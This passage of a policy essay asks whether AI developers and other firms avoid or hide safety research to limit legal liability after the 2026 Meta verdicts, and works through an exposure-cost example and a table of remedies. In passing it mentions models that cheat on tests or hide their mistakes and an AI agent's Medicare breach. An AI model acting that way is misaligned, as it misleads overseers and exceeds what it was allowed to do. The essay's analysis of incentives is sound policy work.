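Commentators mostly made predictions after the March 2026 verdicts. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, warned that a company's own research can become a liability. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* said that companies may become less willing to examine harm to users. But Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) quoted the opposite forecast, that companies would reassess their platforms and make sure they understood them.

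Which forecast is right probably depends on how courts treat companies that never studied their risks. Both juries saw Meta's own studies, so the verdicts mainly increase the legal risk of knowing about a danger and hiding it. A company can respond by disclosing more or by studying less. However, Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* describes the trial evidence as a guide to "constructive knowledge", the legal term for what a company should have known. If later juries hold companies responsible for what they should have known, avoiding research will protect them less from lawsuits.

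### Could an AI developer afford not to know?

An AI developer has to do much of its safety research to make a product that works, even if it must disclose the results. A model that cheats on its tests or hides its mistakes, for example, is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

In the worked example, suppose the study also yields product improvements worth $8 million. With a 30% chance of exposure, doing the study and hiding the result now leaves the firm $1 million better off, while not doing the study costs $1.8 million and disclosing the result costs $3 million, so the firm does the study and keeps it secret. With an 80% chance, disclosing still costs $3 million, but not doing the study costs $4.8 million and hiding the result costs $9 million, so the firm publishes. Useful research gives the firm a reason to do the study, but outsiders still need a good chance of exposing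 the result for the firm to publish it.

The public also knows that the large developers test their models for certain dangers. If one of them stopped publishing its results on cyberattacks, customers and officials would have good reason to suspect that the results were bad.

A developer's silence would be less suspicious on subjects it may never have studied. TechDefused quotes Kate Blocker, who says that AI companies study how their models behave but that there is "a significant gap" in research on how chatbots affect child development. A study of those effects would do little to make a chatbot more capable, and it could give bereaved families evidence for their lawsuits. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done one, so Dye's explanation of silence applies.

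A developer can also run a test and not follow up on a worrying result, or keep its agents' logs without searching them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing its old runs. California's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that searches less will have fewer incidents to report.

### Making ignorance expensive

Lawmakers could change the firm's calculation by requiring tests, rewarding prompt disclosure, or holding firms liable for what they should have known. The table shows the firm's cheapest choice under each remedy, using the original example without the $8 million benefit.

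| Remedy | 30% chance of exposure | 80% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | No study ($1.8 million) | No study ($4.8 million) |
| The law requires the study | Study and hide ($7 million) | Study and disclose ($11 million) |
| Prompt disclosure costs $10 million instead of $50 million | No study ($1.8 million) | Study and disclose ($3 million) |
| A firm that never looked pays $100 million, like one that hid a danger | No study ($6 million) | Study and disclose ($11 million) |
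| Required study and cheaper disclosure together | Study and disclose ($3 million) | Study and disclose ($3 million) |

Wagner proposes using injury lawsuits to enforce a duty to test products. If a manufacturer had not done minimal testing, perhaps one or two short laboratory studies, the court would presume that its product caused the plaintiff's illness, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. A manufacturer that had done comprehensive tests and found its product safe would be immune. Companies would get five to ten years' notice.

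This still requires somebody to fall ill. Lin (2010) argues in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* that courts should treat the failure to test as a public nuisance in itself, so that they could order tests before anyone has proved an injury. Wagner later built on law professor Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", which would use lawsuits to make companies produce missing research. Schachtman objects in *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* that a single study of patients rarely settles whether a product causes a disease, and that drug makers already face extensive testing rules. One court-ordered study may indeed prove little, but his point about drugs doesn't apply to chatbots, which need no comparable approval before sale.

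A law that requires firms to test must also require them to report the results, or a firm may do the study and hide what it found. For AI models, officials would have to update the list of tests often, since a developer could otherwise meet last year's requirements while ignoring a new danger.

**Credit for prompt disclosure.** A regulator could reduce the fines for a firm that reports a danger quickly. The EPA's amnesty worked this way, but it brought in only studies that companies had already done. If a danger is unlikely to come to light, lower fines alone give a firm little reason to start a new study. Lower fines are easier to justify than lower compensation, which would make injured customers pay for the firm's reward.

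**Liability for what a firm should have known.** Courts have sometimes penalised firms for failing to learn about or record their risks. In *Elam v. Alcolac*, a Missouri case that Wagner discusses, a chemical plant had not recorded its toxic releases, so its neighbours couldn't show exactly what they had breathed in. The court ruled for them anyway, because the company's conduct had made that proof impossible. The same approach could help people harmed by an AI agent whose developer kept no logs. It is harder to apply fairly to a study that nobody had thought of doing, because a danger can look obvious to a jury after the harm has happened. It also has little effect when the danger is unlikely to come to light.

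In the example, only combining a required study with cheaper disclosure works at both levels of exposure. This assumes that the regulator can make firms do the study, but it is easier to check whether a firm has done a study than whether it has hidden a result. If the law names the test and sets a date for the report, officials can see when a report is missing.
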